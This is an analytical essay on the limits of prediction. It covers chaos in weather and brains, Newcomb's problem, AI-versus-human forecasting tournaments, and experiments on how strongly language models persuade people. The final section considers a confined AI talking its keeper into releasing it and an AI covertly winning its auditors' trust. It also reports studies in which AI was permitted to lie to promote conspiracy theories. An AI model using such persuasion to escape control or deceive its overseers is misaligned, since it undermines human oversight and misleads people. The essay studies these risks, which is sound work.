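AI weather models also lack the fast error growth that is supposed to set the limit. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade in Probabilistic Machine Learning Weather Prediction Models*, found that four such models poorly reproduce the rapid early growth of small-scale errors. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, attribute this to training data that omit small, fast motions. They also trained a model to run the weather backwards, and it stayed accurate for 6.5 days, even though this should be hopeless because friction and mixing erase information about earlier conditions. Among the versions of Pangu-Weather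 they compared, the one that advances 24 hours at a time was useful for 9.3 days, while the one that advances one hour at a time showed something closer to the butterfly effect and was useful for only 2.0 days.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues conclude that the coarse models forecast well because they learn the average effect of small motions on large ones without inheriting the errors. This helps practical forecasting, but a model with no small eddies can't be used to measure how quickly real ones spoil a forecast. Vonich and Hakim had offered the opposite interpretation, that small errors may have little influence on large weather systems, and nobody has ruled this out. For now, the AI results bear on the practical limit, which can still be extended, and leave the limit in principle uncertain. Showing that the two-week figure is wrong would require forecasts issued in advance that are still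 right about individual days after a month.

Other work aims to forecast the period from two to six weeks ahead, which forecasters call the "predictability desert" (Paul, 2026, *New weather model may finally offer a reliable six-week forecast*). *ИИ научил прогнозы погоды заглядывать на месяц вперед* (Губайловский) describes a method from Microsoft, MIT and the European forecasting centre that improves forecasts for weeks three and four by correcting the consistent errors of existing models. This needn't conflict with Lorenz, because slow influences such as the warm Pacific waters of El Niño can make a month wetter than usual, and a forecaster can know that without knowing which days it will rain.

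### What stays predictable

The statistics of a chaotic system may remain predictable long after its exact state has become unpredictable. Nobody can predict where a pinball will be after 30 bounces, but a simulation of a million launches gives the chance that it leaves on the left. Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran nine AI weather models for two simulated years in *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?* Several broke down, but Aurora and SFNO kept a realistic cycle of seasons. Aurora recovered realistic weather even when it started from a picture of a cat. It relies on the calendar to do this. When given January's weather labelled as June's, it switched to summer conditions within days.

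Heninger and Johnson accept that a chaotic system's statistics can remain predictable after exact forecasts fail, and that a superintelligence might be better than people at finding such statistics. But they say statistical prediction also fails in two kinds of system: those whose statistics drift unpredictably, and those that can settle into several patterns of behaviour, with tiny initial differences deciding which. Statistics are also more useful for some purposes than others. An insurer with a million policies needs only the average number of storms, but the average doesn't help a plan that requires a storm over one harbour on a particular day.

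### Steering instead of predicting

An agent that can act on a system may not need a long forecast. The physicist Freeman Dyson recalled John von Neumann saying, around 1950, that computers would let people predict the stable processes in the atmosphere and control the unstable ones. Instability helps someone who wants control, because a small push in the right place has a large effect.

The pinball is much easier to steer than to predict. Suppose a machine measures the ball's position to a tenth of a millimetre before every bounce and nudges it back on course. The error grows fivefold, to half a millimetre, by the next disk, where the machine corrects it again. Ignoring errors in the nudges themselves, the ball is still within half a millimetre of its intended path after a thousand bounces. With the same camera but no corrections, it would be far off that path after four.

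Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed in 1990 that the method works for chaotic systems in general, provided someone can adjust them slightly. Chaotic motion keeps passing close to paths that would repeat forever if the system stayed exactly on them. The controller waits until the system comes near one of these paths, then makes a tiny change on each circuit to put it back where errors shrink instead of growing. This requires knowing how the system behaves near that path, but not a model of everything else. Experimenters used the technique the same year to make a chaotically buckling metal ribbon move regularly. On a larger scale, NASA sent an old satellite, ISEE-3, past the Moon five times and on to a comet in the early 1980s, using small amounts of leftover fuel in a region where slight changes of course have large consequences.

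Steering a chaotic system requires, among other things, a steady supply of information. If errors grow fivefold per bounce, the controller must receive at least log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits of new measurement per bounce to stop them from growing. Control theorists have proved a minimum of this kind for unstable systems. Some systems can be stabilized without measurement. For example, a pendulum balances upside down if a motor shakes its pivot fast enough, but only while the motor keeps running. When a controller loses contact with a chaotic system, the errors start growing again, and the horizon formula gives how long its influence over the exact outcome will last.

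Von Neumann's hope of controlling the weather has run into this difficulty. The controller would have to observe the atmosphere in fine detail, everywhere it mattered, and keep pushing for as long as it wanted a particular outcome. Every unmeasured gust can have as much effect as a deliberate push of the same size. Opponents make the task harder, since they can push back or cut off the controller's access. Repeated correction therefore works well for an agent with continuing access to a system, but it doesn't help one that can act only once and must then wait, as in stories where a single remark sets off a long chain of events.

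### Does the argument prove too much?

People can be good at pinball even though the ball's path can be chaotic, which AI Impacts raises as an objection to its own essay. It answers that professionals avoid the parts of the table where the path is chaotic. They catch the ball on a flipper, then aim it carefully at a ramp that scores well and returns it.

This is a fair account of expert play, but it contradicts the essay's statement that without prediction "you cannot plan a strategy that allows you to perform consistently well". The professionals do plan such a strategy, and it works because it never requires them to know what happens after 12 bounces. The calculation limits how far ahead the game can be predicted, but it does not establish a maximum score.

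The same objection applies to the broader argument that a superintelligence couldn't achieve much more than people do, because chaos is common and plans depend on prediction. Those premises would also imply that people can't farm or cross oceans. People do both without a forecast for next month, by storing grain and building ships that survive storms. A defender of the argument would have to show that humans have already found nearly all the regularities worth finding.

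Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that forecasting the weather from past records alone would take about 10³⁰ years of data. AI models now do it with about 40 years. The earlier estimate assumed that a forecaster would search the records for a day almost identical to today, whereas neural networks learn general patterns.

Heninger and Johnson's narrower claim is still right despite the objection. Some tasks do have a low ceiling on performance, and daily weather forecasting may be one of them. If forecasts are good for ten days and the limit is about fifteen, even a perfect forecaster could add only about five days. Five more days could still be very useful to one side in a conflict. In June 1944 the Allies' forecasters spotted a brief gap in the storms over the English Channel about a day and a half ahead, while German forecasters expected the bad weather to last. Field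 Marshal Rommel, who commanded the defences in Normandy, had gone home for his wife's birthday when the invasion began.

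## Can people and societies be predicted precisely?

The Allied commanders who trusted the weather forecast in June 1944 also had to guess what the German defenders would do. Habits, promises and timetables often make people easier to predict than a storm. But unlike a storm, a person can learn of a prediction and then act differently.

### Copying a brain

A superintelligence might try to predict exactly what someone will do by running a copy of that person's brain. AI Impacts argues that the copy would soon diverge from the person, because parts of the nervous system are chaotic and magnify small differences, as a pinball table does.

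According to Nautilus' *Your Brain Is on the Brink of Chaos*, the strongest evidence for chaos in the nervous system comes from single cells. The squid's giant axon, an unusually thick nerve fibre, rests at some concentrations of sodium, fires regularly at others, and fires in unpredictable bursts in between. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) reviews experiments on larger networks. When a light flashes fewer than nine times a second, the nerve cells of the retina respond to every flash in the same way. Above nine flashes a second, the response repeats only every second flash, above twelve every fourth, and above fifteen it never settles into a pattern. In connected cells from a guinea pig's brain, small differences doubled every 5 to 10 milliseconds.

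The evidence for chaos in whole brains is more ambiguous. Electrodes on the scalp record millions of cells at once, and researchers disagree about whether normal recordings show chaos or just noise. Recordings made during epileptic seizures are clearly chaotic, with small differences doubling every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds.

AI Impacts concludes that even the most accurate copy physics allows would stop matching the original within a second, but it confuses the time an error takes to grow with the time it takes to ruin the forecast. By the horizon formula, if a copy starts out accurate to one part in a million, its error can double about 20 times before the forecast is ruined. This takes 0.1 to 0.2 seconds at the guinea pig's rate and 6 to 10 seconds at the rate of a seizure. The correction doesn't make exact prediction possible, because following a brain for an hour at even the slower rate would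 require measuring its starting state to at least 7,200 binary digits.

The calculation covers only behaviour that depends on the chaotic details, and much behaviour doesn't. Someone asked to add 17 and 25 will say 42 whichever neuron fires first. A waiter who knows that a customer is vegetarian can predict that she won't order the steak. AI Impacts accepts that some of the brain's activity isn't chaotic, and that chaos with stable statistics can still produce predictable behaviour. Software already uses such regularities. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (Sotala, 2016) cites a program that, without modelling any neurons, judged people's personalities from their Facebook "likes" slightly more accurately than their friends did.

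AI Impacts suggests that the rules of thumb people get from empathy may predict behaviour about as well as anything can, and that a detailed simulation might do worse. It compares this with the weather, where historical averages eventually beat the most detailed model. But weather models beat the averages up to about ten days ahead, and nobody knows the equivalent period for a person.

In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), Scott Aaronson asks whether anyone could obtain the brain's starting state in the first place. Quantum mechanics forbids any procedure that perfectly copies an unknown quantum state. People can still copy software because a computer's circuits keep each bit clearly at 0 or 1 whatever the individual atoms are doing. Aaronson asks whether the brain has a similar layer, such as the pattern and strength of the connections between its cells, that a scanner could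 record and that would determine what the person does. If it does, the quantum details don't matter. But if the random opening of a few molecular channels can determine whether a neuron fires, and that neuron can change a decision, a scanner that left the person alive might never collect enough information.

Aaronson would count a machine as a successful predictor even if it gave only well-founded probabilities, as physicists do for the decay of a radioactive atom. He treats the existence of a copyable layer as an open question for experiment. He also suggests, as speculation, that human unpredictability might trace back to quantum states left over from the early universe.

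The rule against copying quantum states is a limit in principle, but it excludes only perfect copies. Two cups of tea cool at nearly the same rate even though their quantum states differ. Whether an imperfect copy of a brain is good enough depends on what is being predicted, and so far nobody has made even a crude copy work for a simple animal. AI Impacts notes that biologists have known the wiring of a worm's 302 neurons since 1986, yet as of 2023 no simulation behaved like the worm. Lack of funding is part of the reason, so the failure is poor evidence of a permanent barrier.

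### How accurate must Omega be?

Newcomb's problem doesn't require an exact copy of anyone's brain. By the earlier calculation, Omega's accuracy only has to exceed 50.05% to make taking the closed box alone the better choice for a player who treats the choice as evidence. For a visible prize *T* and a hidden prize *M*, the threshold is 1/2 + *T*/(2*M*), so a visible prize of $500,000 would raise it to 75%.

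An ordinary person could probably predict players' choices with 50.05% accuracy. The philosopher Robert Nozick, who published the puzzle in 1969, reported that almost everyone he asked found the right choice obvious, but that they split about evenly on which choice that was. Omega could therefore ask each player's opinion a week earlier and predict that they would act on it. Greater accuracy wouldn't settle the philosophical dispute. Those who take both boxes argue that the money is already in place or it isn't, so giving up a thousand dollars can't help, however accurate Omega is.

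A player who tosses a coin to decide would reduce any predictor's accuracy to 50%, so Nozick added a rule that Omega leaves the closed box empty if it foresees the coin toss.

### Doing the opposite

Suppose Omega must predict which of two buttons, left or right, a player will press, and must show the player its prediction first. If the player always presses the other button, the prediction will be wrong, even if Omega knows exactly how the player will respond to each prediction. A program of a few lines can play this way, so the result doesn't depend on free will or the complexity of the brain. It is a limit in principle on what a forecaster can truthfully announce, and it doesn't apply if Omega keeps its prediction hidden until the player has pressed a button.

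In 1965 the philosopher Michael Scriven argued that a chooser determined to be unpredictable could defeat even a prediction sealed in an envelope. With the same data as the predictor and enough computing power, the chooser could work out what the prediction must be and then do the opposite. David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied the following year that Scriven had assumed both sides could have enough time to finish their calculations. The predictor has to work out everything the chooser will do, including the chooser's calculations about the predictor. If each can succeed only by simulating the other in full and then doing a little more work, each needs more steps than the other, which is impossible.

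In Lewis and Richardson's reply, the side with more computing power wins. Someone could in principle build a chooser that defeats any given predictor of this kind, or a predictor that succeeds against any given chooser of this kind. But a human facing a machine that thinks a million times faster couldn't defeat its predictions this way, because the human couldn't carry out the simulation that Scriven's argument requires.

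The physicist David Wolpert proved a more general result in 2008. He defined an inference device as anything that answers a yes-or-no question about the world when someone sets it up to do so. The definition covers forecasters, measuring instruments and memories, whatever the laws of physics or the device's computing power. No such device can answer every question correctly, since it must get "Will your answer to this question be no?" wrong.

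Two devices can't always infer each other's answers either, provided that people can choose each device's question independently. Suppose someone asks the first device, "Will the second answer yes?" and asks the second, "Will the first answer no?" If the first answers yes, it is right only if the second also answers yes, but the second would then be wrong that the first answers no. If the first answers no, it is right only if the second also answers no, but the second would then be wrong to deny that the first answers no. Either way, at least one of them is mistaken. Under this condition, a world can't contain two all-knowing superintelligences that each foresee whatever the other will say.

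Wolpert's theorem guarantees only that some question will produce an error, not that errors will be common. A machine that failed only on questions about its own answers would still be a formidable forecaster. Ganguly (2025) makes the related argument in *Dual Computational Horizons* that no program can work out its own prediction horizon for every chaotic system, but he only sketches a proof. Even if the argument holds, a forecaster can still estimate the horizon for a particular system, as meteorologists do by comparing old forecasts with what happened.

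A published forecast can also be correct even when people react against it. In 1954 the economist Herbert Simon considered a pollster whose published prediction changes how people vote. Suppose a candidate would win 60% of the vote if nobody published a poll, but loses a quarter of a point for every point by which a published forecast exceeds 50%, because some supporters stay at home. A forecast of 60% would be wrong, because the candidate would get 57.5%, but a forecast of 58% would lower the result by two points and so be correct. Simon showed that there is always a forecast that stays correct after it is published if the result changes continuously with the number announced. The player with two buttons defeats Omega because that player's response jumps between two options instead of changing continuously.

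### Leaving it to a coin

A person who can't outthink a predictor can still choose at random. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match, while the other wins if they don't. A player who tosses a fair coin will win half the time on average, even if the opponent has a complete description of the player's brain. Game theorists call a random choice with fixed odds a mixed strategy. In 1928, John von Neumann proved that every two-player game with finitely many options, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, has a mixed strategy that guarantees the best average result available against an opponent who knows the odds.

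That guarantee may still be poor. Suppose that each night a guard can protect only one of two warehouses, which hold goods worth $1 million and $3 million, and a thief robs one. If the thief can predict the guard's choice, the guard's best fixed plan is to protect the $3 million warehouse every night, and the thief takes $1 million each time. If the guard instead chooses at random each night, with a 75% chance of protecting the $3 million warehouse, the thief expects $750,000 from either target. This removes the advantage of prediction, because no amount of intelligence can improve the thief's guess. But the guard still loses $750,000 a night on average, and a cleverer thief might find a way to rob both warehouses.

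Random choice also requires a real source of randomness, because people who try to choose randomly in their heads fall into patterns. In the 1950s David Hagelbarger, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, built a relay machine that played matching pennies by detecting simple patterns in its opponent's recent choices. It won 5,218 of 9,795 rounds (53%) against people at the laboratory. The machine had almost no memory and its opponents were trying to be unpredictable, but it still predicted them more accurately than Newcomb's problem requires.

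### How predictable is a life?

Predicting how someone's life will go is harder than guessing their next move in a game. Matthew Salganik and colleagues tested how well life outcomes can be predicted in the Fragile Families Challenge, reported in 2020. It used data from a study that had followed 4,242 American families, most with unmarried parents, since the birth of a child around 2000. By the time the child was nine, researchers had collected 12,942 variables about each family. For half of the families, the organisers also released six outcomes from age 15, including the child's school grades, the family's material hardship and whether it had been evicted. Using this data, 160 teams built models, which the organisers scored on families whose outcomes they had held back.

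The score was the share of variance explained, which is 0 for a model no better than guessing the average and 1 for a perfect one. The best models scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A score of 0.2 means the typical error was only about 11% smaller than the error from guessing the average. These models did little better than a simple regression with four variables that experts had chosen. The teams' predictions were closer to one another than to the truth, even though the teams used many different methods.

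The teams built these models in 2017, before large language models, and had little more than 2,000 families to learn from. A current model would have general knowledge about schools, landlords and illness that the earlier ones lacked. But it would be given the same questionnaire answers, and the agreement between the teams' very different methods suggests that much of the information needed for accurate prediction wasn't in the data.

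In a 2024 study, Ian Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families to investigate what was missing. They divided the prediction errors into two types. *Learning error* arises when a model misses a pattern in the data, perhaps because it has too few examples. More families or a better algorithm would reduce it. *Irreducible error* remains even with a perfect algorithm, because the survey left out something important, measured it badly, or took place before it happened. For example, a survey taken when a child is nine can't record a parent falling ill three years later.

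"Irreducible" here means that the error can't be reduced using that set of variables. An AI with access to a family's messages, medical records and bank accounts could remove some of the error, so most of it reflects a resource limit. Some error might remain under any amount of surveillance, since whether two cars crash can depend on one driver setting off a second later.

A forecast with a low score can still be useful. Suppose half of all families have a 2% chance of eviction and the other half a 10% chance, and a model correctly identifies which group each family is in. It would explain less than 3% of the variance, because most families in both groups keep their homes. A charity could still use it to direct help to the families with five times the risk.

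### Machines against expert forecasters

Public events are a better test of current AI, because forecasters can record their predictions in advance and anyone can check them against the results. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs tournaments in which bots compete against professional forecasters with strong records. In spring 2026 it asked 173 bots about 297 events, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter, and ten professionals answered 99 of the same questions. The bots couldn't see the professionals' forecasts. All the questions resolved between January and May, so the forecasts were made at most about five months ahead.

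Metaculus combined the forecasts of the ten best bots and compared them with the professionals' combined forecasts. The table gives the bots' average score per question, with earlier and later results from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). Zero would be a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Tournament | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
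| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap is far too small to distinguish from luck, since two equally skilled teams would show a gap at least that large about 93% of the time by chance. Human professionals still took the top four individual places, down from the top nine in spring.

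A bot has also won a contest open to everyone. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August a bot called laertes led the summer Metaculus Cup with 661 points, ahead of the best human's 621, and that bots held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with a company that makes such bots, but a year earlier he had written that language models couldn't compete with the best people. In September, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reported that an AI had won a seasonal Cup for the first time.

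The other main comparison uses superforecasters, the psychologist Philip Tetlock's name for the most accurate participants in a large forecasting project. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. At the time, superforecasters led the best model by 0.017, about as much as models had improved in the previous year, and the institute projected that models would match them in November 2026.

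In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets, which often concern one-off events. But the superforecasters had made their predictions in 2024, so the institute had to adjust statistically for the difference in questions, and it acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time.

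Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to the comparison. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but some of its points are sound. The superforecasters of 2024 worked mostly alone and seldom updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally discuss and revise theirs. An AI shown a market price can also repeat it, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. *The copier line* adds that 442 of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench did worse than the market price they saw, and that none demonstrably beat it.

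Good Judgment's other evidence is weaker. It describes a *Financial Times* test in which an AI only matched the market on US interest rates, while superforecasters were 100% sure of a cut in September 2025 and the market probability was in the low 90s. The superforecasters were right, but on one question the difference between 100% and 90% changes the Brier score by only 0.01. Good Judgment also cites Metaculus for the professionals' large lead over the bots, but that lead had almost disappeared by spring 2026.

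Results from live tournaments deserve more trust than earlier announcements that AI had beaten superforecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026* explains that those studies tested models on questions whose answers were already public, which can let information about the outcome leak into the test.

None of this shows that machines can predict events years ahead. In *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), which tests models on events in simulated worlds, questions about the distant future were harder than those about the near future. The best of nine models, GPT-5.1, averaged 0.220, only a little better than always answering 50%, although OpenAI has since released much stronger models. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, thinks AI now equals or beats the best people on traditional questions, but says nobody yet knows how far this success extends to other kinds. One such kind is the conditional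 forecast, such as how a Democratic victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. A planner needs conditional forecasts to compare the consequences of possible actions.

### Does intelligence matter less further ahead?

In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, Barak and Edelman argue that extra intelligence is less valuable the further ahead a plan reaches. A sophisticated forecaster does much better than a simple rule of thumb over short periods, but both do worse over longer ones, until the forecaster is no better than the rule. They conclude that AI will have a large advantage in work that others can judge once it is finished, such as designing a bridge, and a much smaller one in leading a company or a country for a decade. In their thought experiment, a firm run entirely by AI competes against one with AI engineers and a human chief executive, and they expect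 the all-AI firm to have little advantage.

Their evidence from human careers is cognitive test scores that the Swedish army recorded for men who later entered various occupations. They think the jobs in the upper part of the table have longer horizons, either in time or in the number of people involved.

| Occupation | Score | Standard deviations above average |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 |
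| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 |
| Political scientists | 6.8 | 0.9 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 |

The table only weakly supports the claim. Among chief executives, scores rise with the size of the firm, even though larger firms should have longer horizons by Barak and Edelman's definition. The heads of the largest firms score almost the same as lawyers. Barak and Edelman add that if intelligence were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scores, about three standard deviations above average. Leaders fall well short of that, but so do doctors, and few people would conclude that intelligence matters little in medicine.

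AI Impacts suggests another explanation for the Swedish scores: leaders also need qualities such as charisma, and firms may accept somewhat less intelligence to get them. It also separates two claims that Barak and Edelman treat as one. Each further gain in intelligence does bring less benefit in a chaotic system, but people needn't be close to the best possible performance, because finding the best rules of thumb and knowing when to use them may still take great skill. Humans are also bad at many things that aren't inherently unpredictable. AI Impacts accepts that the argument narrows the likely gap between humans and AI, but not that it brings the gap close to zero.

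Repeated correction can serve a distant goal as well as keep a pinball on course. A chief executive who wants to dominate a market in ten years can revise the plan every quarter, which requires forty good short-range forecasts instead of one impossible long-range forecast. Barak and Edelman could answer that people with AI advisers would have the same short-range forecasts. That is a good reply, but the outcome would then depend on who has better advisers and acts faster on their advice, not on any limit to long-range prediction.

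### How much room is left above the experts?

Sotala thinks an AI could forecast far better than people do, despite real limits on prediction. His best evidence is the variation among humans. In Tetlock's project, superforecasters were more accurate about events 300 days away than the other participants were about events 100 days away. They had no special expertise on most of the questions, and some worked on their forecasts for only a few hours a day. If differences between people can triple the useful range of a forecast, it would be odd if the best human forecasters were already at the limit of what is possible.

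Sotala also identifies human weaknesses that a machine might not share. The psychologist Gary Klein found that people's mental simulations usually involve no more than about three causes and six steps. One professor Klein studied used inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange to forecast Poland's change to a market economy. The forecast was fairly accurate, but unemployment rose more slowly than the professor expected because the government was slow to close failing factories. A program could include many more causes in one explicit model and add the government's caution after the first error. It could also investigate several parts of a question at once and share findings between them.

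According to the Forecasting Research Institute, Cassi's system works partly in this way. It breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for current information on them, and combines the forecasts of several models. So far, this has brought AI level with the experts, but AI has not been shown to beat them by the wide margin Sotala describes.

Some long-range questions probably have no good answer for anyone. Sotala quotes a thought experiment by Klein and Daniel Kahneman about how the twentieth century would have gone if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. The sex of each depended on which of millions of sperm arrived first, which no forecaster could have known a year earlier. Sotala replies, following Tetlock, that the consequences of a surprise are often easier to foresee than the surprise itself. Few people expected the attacks of 11 September 2001,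 but soon afterwards a good forecaster could have predicted whether the United States would threaten the Taliban.

Better tools also make more things predictable. Weather forecasting was largely guesswork until meteorologists had a theory of the atmosphere. No intelligence could forecast a person's every word exactly, correctly tell someone what they will do when they are determined to do otherwise, or guess a fair coin toss with better than even odds. But no comparable argument shows that 20% of the variance in children's grades is the most anyone could predict, or that superforecasters are as good as political forecasting can get.

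The next few tournaments may help to locate that second ceiling. If the bots' scores against the professionals keep rising, people were well short of it. If much stronger models stay level with the professionals, it may not be possible to forecast such questions much more accurately a few months ahead.

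## Could a superintelligence persuade anyone of anything?

A persuader needs to know how to make a choice more likely, but doesn't need to predict exactly what someone will do. The limits on predicting people therefore don't settle how far a superintelligence could influence them. Yudkowsky thought text alone would be enough to take over someone's mind. Language models now talk to people through text alone, and researchers have measured how much these conversations change what people think.

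"Persuade anyone" is ambiguous. It could describe a machine that can always find somebody who will agree, or a machine that nobody can resist. It helps to separate four grades of persuasive power:

- *mass persuasion*, which moves more people than human persuaders can, or moves them further on average;
- *targeted persuasion*, which moves one chosen person on one chosen matter;
- *persuasion against interest*, which gets people to give up something they care about strongly, such as their savings or their safety;
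- *covert persuasion*, which changes people's views over a long time without their noticing.

A confined AI that tries to talk its keeper into releasing it must persuade a particular person to act against their duty and probably their interests. An AI that wants to tip a close election needs only mass persuasion. One that wants its auditors to gradually trust it more needs covert persuasion. One that only needs some human helpers can use whoever agrees. In role-played tests, people acting as a confined AI have sometimes talked their keepers into releasing them, but a game is weak evidence of how a keeper with something real to lose would respond.

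Writers also disagree about what counts as persuasion. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, reserves the word for giving people reasons they can inspect and reject. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, includes deception, building relationships and shaping what people pay attention to. The wider definition suits questions about takeover better, because a hostile AI would have no reason to argue fairly.

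### Machines against debaters and canvassers

The best evidence on mass persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, each volunteer rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages for about 14 minutes with a partner who argued for it, and rated it again. The partner was either an AI or a person, and the researchers didn't say which. A control group chatted with an AI about something other than politics. The table gives the average change in rating compared with that group.

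| Persuader | Shift in points |
|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI held to a debater's speed and message length | about 10 |
| AI without those restrictions | about 13 |

All 56 human debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them spent two four-hour sessions with a tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. Their score then rose by about a point, which could be due to chance. None of the 275 people who acted as persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

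The same data are evidence against irresistible persuasion. Among volunteers who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking with a human. About half of those who talked with an AI therefore still did not support it, on questions where they had nothing to lose by changing sides.

The fourth experiment measured donations to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising funds for the charity, and each volunteer could donate any part of a £1 bonus. A conversation with the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence compared with the control group, and one with a canvasser raised it by 6.6 pence. The AI's effect was more than three times as large, though the ratio is rough because the canvassers' true effect could be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. Linch objects that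 the result may not carry over to real donations, since nobody could give more than a pound.

The same group's *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also found sizeable effects on political behaviour. But the conversations that change opinions most aren't necessarily the best at changing behaviour. Hackenburg and colleagues note that dense information, which works so well on attitudes, had proved less effective at getting people to act.

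### Why the machines win

The AI in these experiments won by having more to say, not by finding the one irresistible sentence that a superintelligence finds in stories. A debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited the AI to a debater's pace and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. These limits cut the number of checkable claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12. Across all the human and AI groups, this number accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasive effect.

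Reading speed limits how much an AI can gain by making more claims. Adults read about 240 words a minute, so six replies of 294 words take about seven minutes to read. That is already half of a typical conversation, so the AI could perhaps double the number of claims. Going from 12 claims to 37 added 4.2 points, or 2.6 points per doubling, so another doubling might add about 2.6 more. To do much better, a superintelligence would have to choose better claims or get people to talk for longer.

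*Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conversations about conspiracy theories, suggests that choosing the right facts matters more than the totals imply. The AI's effect on beliefs fell sharply when it had to persuade people without evidence or counter-arguments. Telling it to be brief halved the length of the conversations and cut the number of claims by a third, but did not detectably weaken the effect. A few facts that address a person's reasons for a belief may therefore be enough to change their mind.

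Larger models are more persuasive, but persuasiveness grows slowly with size. Simon summarises an experiment by the UK's AI Security Institute and others in which more than 42,000 people discussed political issues with 19 models. Opinions shifted by about 10 points on average. Each tenfold increase in training computation added about 1.6 points, and at that rate another 10 points would take roughly two million times as much computation. Extra training aimed at persuasion had a larger effect than size, and so did a simple instruction to use plenty of facts. Tailoring the message to the listener's attitudes and demographics had little effect.

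These results come from models that developers had built mainly for other purposes, so they can't show where the trend ends. An earlier study found that small models could already match humans in single messages, and according to Bocconi University's account of it, the limits may shift with special training and longer conversations. Current models also differ meaningfully in how persuasive they are. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven of them on 19,145 people. The models outperformed standard campaign advertisements, with Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least.

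### Does the claim have to be true?

An AI may not need good evidence to persuade people. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested this with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. They told the AI to argue for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. It could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, and people who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the AI as more informative than those who heard the case against it.

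The truth had some advantages. Large changes of mind came more often from arguments against the conspiracy theory than from arguments for it, and a later correction reversed the effect of the arguments for it. Instructing the AI to say only accurate things made it much worse at promoting conspiracies. However, the participants had no settled view beforehand, and the result doesn't extend to beliefs that people can check by direct observation.

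Hackenburg and colleagues found that listeners were poor at spotting falsehoods. The share of a partner's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether the listener thought the partner had lied or made things up. The UK AI Security Institute reports that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate, and suggests that a model asked for ever more facts may run out of reliable ones. A superintelligence would know more facts, so it might need to lie less often.

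### Eight weeks of hints

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested covert persuasion. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a chatbot that argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up, without telling them it was trying to persuade them. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points.

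Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, since a chatbot can't force its users into an open argument. The covert chatbot didn't need an open argument, but it had to wait for users to bring up a relevant subject, and few people chat about economic policy every day. An AI that raised the subject itself would have more chances to persuade people, but they would be more likely to notice.

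That risk may be small. *Whale You Go Green?* (2026) cites research in which people seldom detected manipulative turns in a conversation, although a warning at the right moment made them less likely to comply. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that briefly teaching people about AI gives them some protection. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) names excessive agreeableness as one way chatbots influence people who may not notice.

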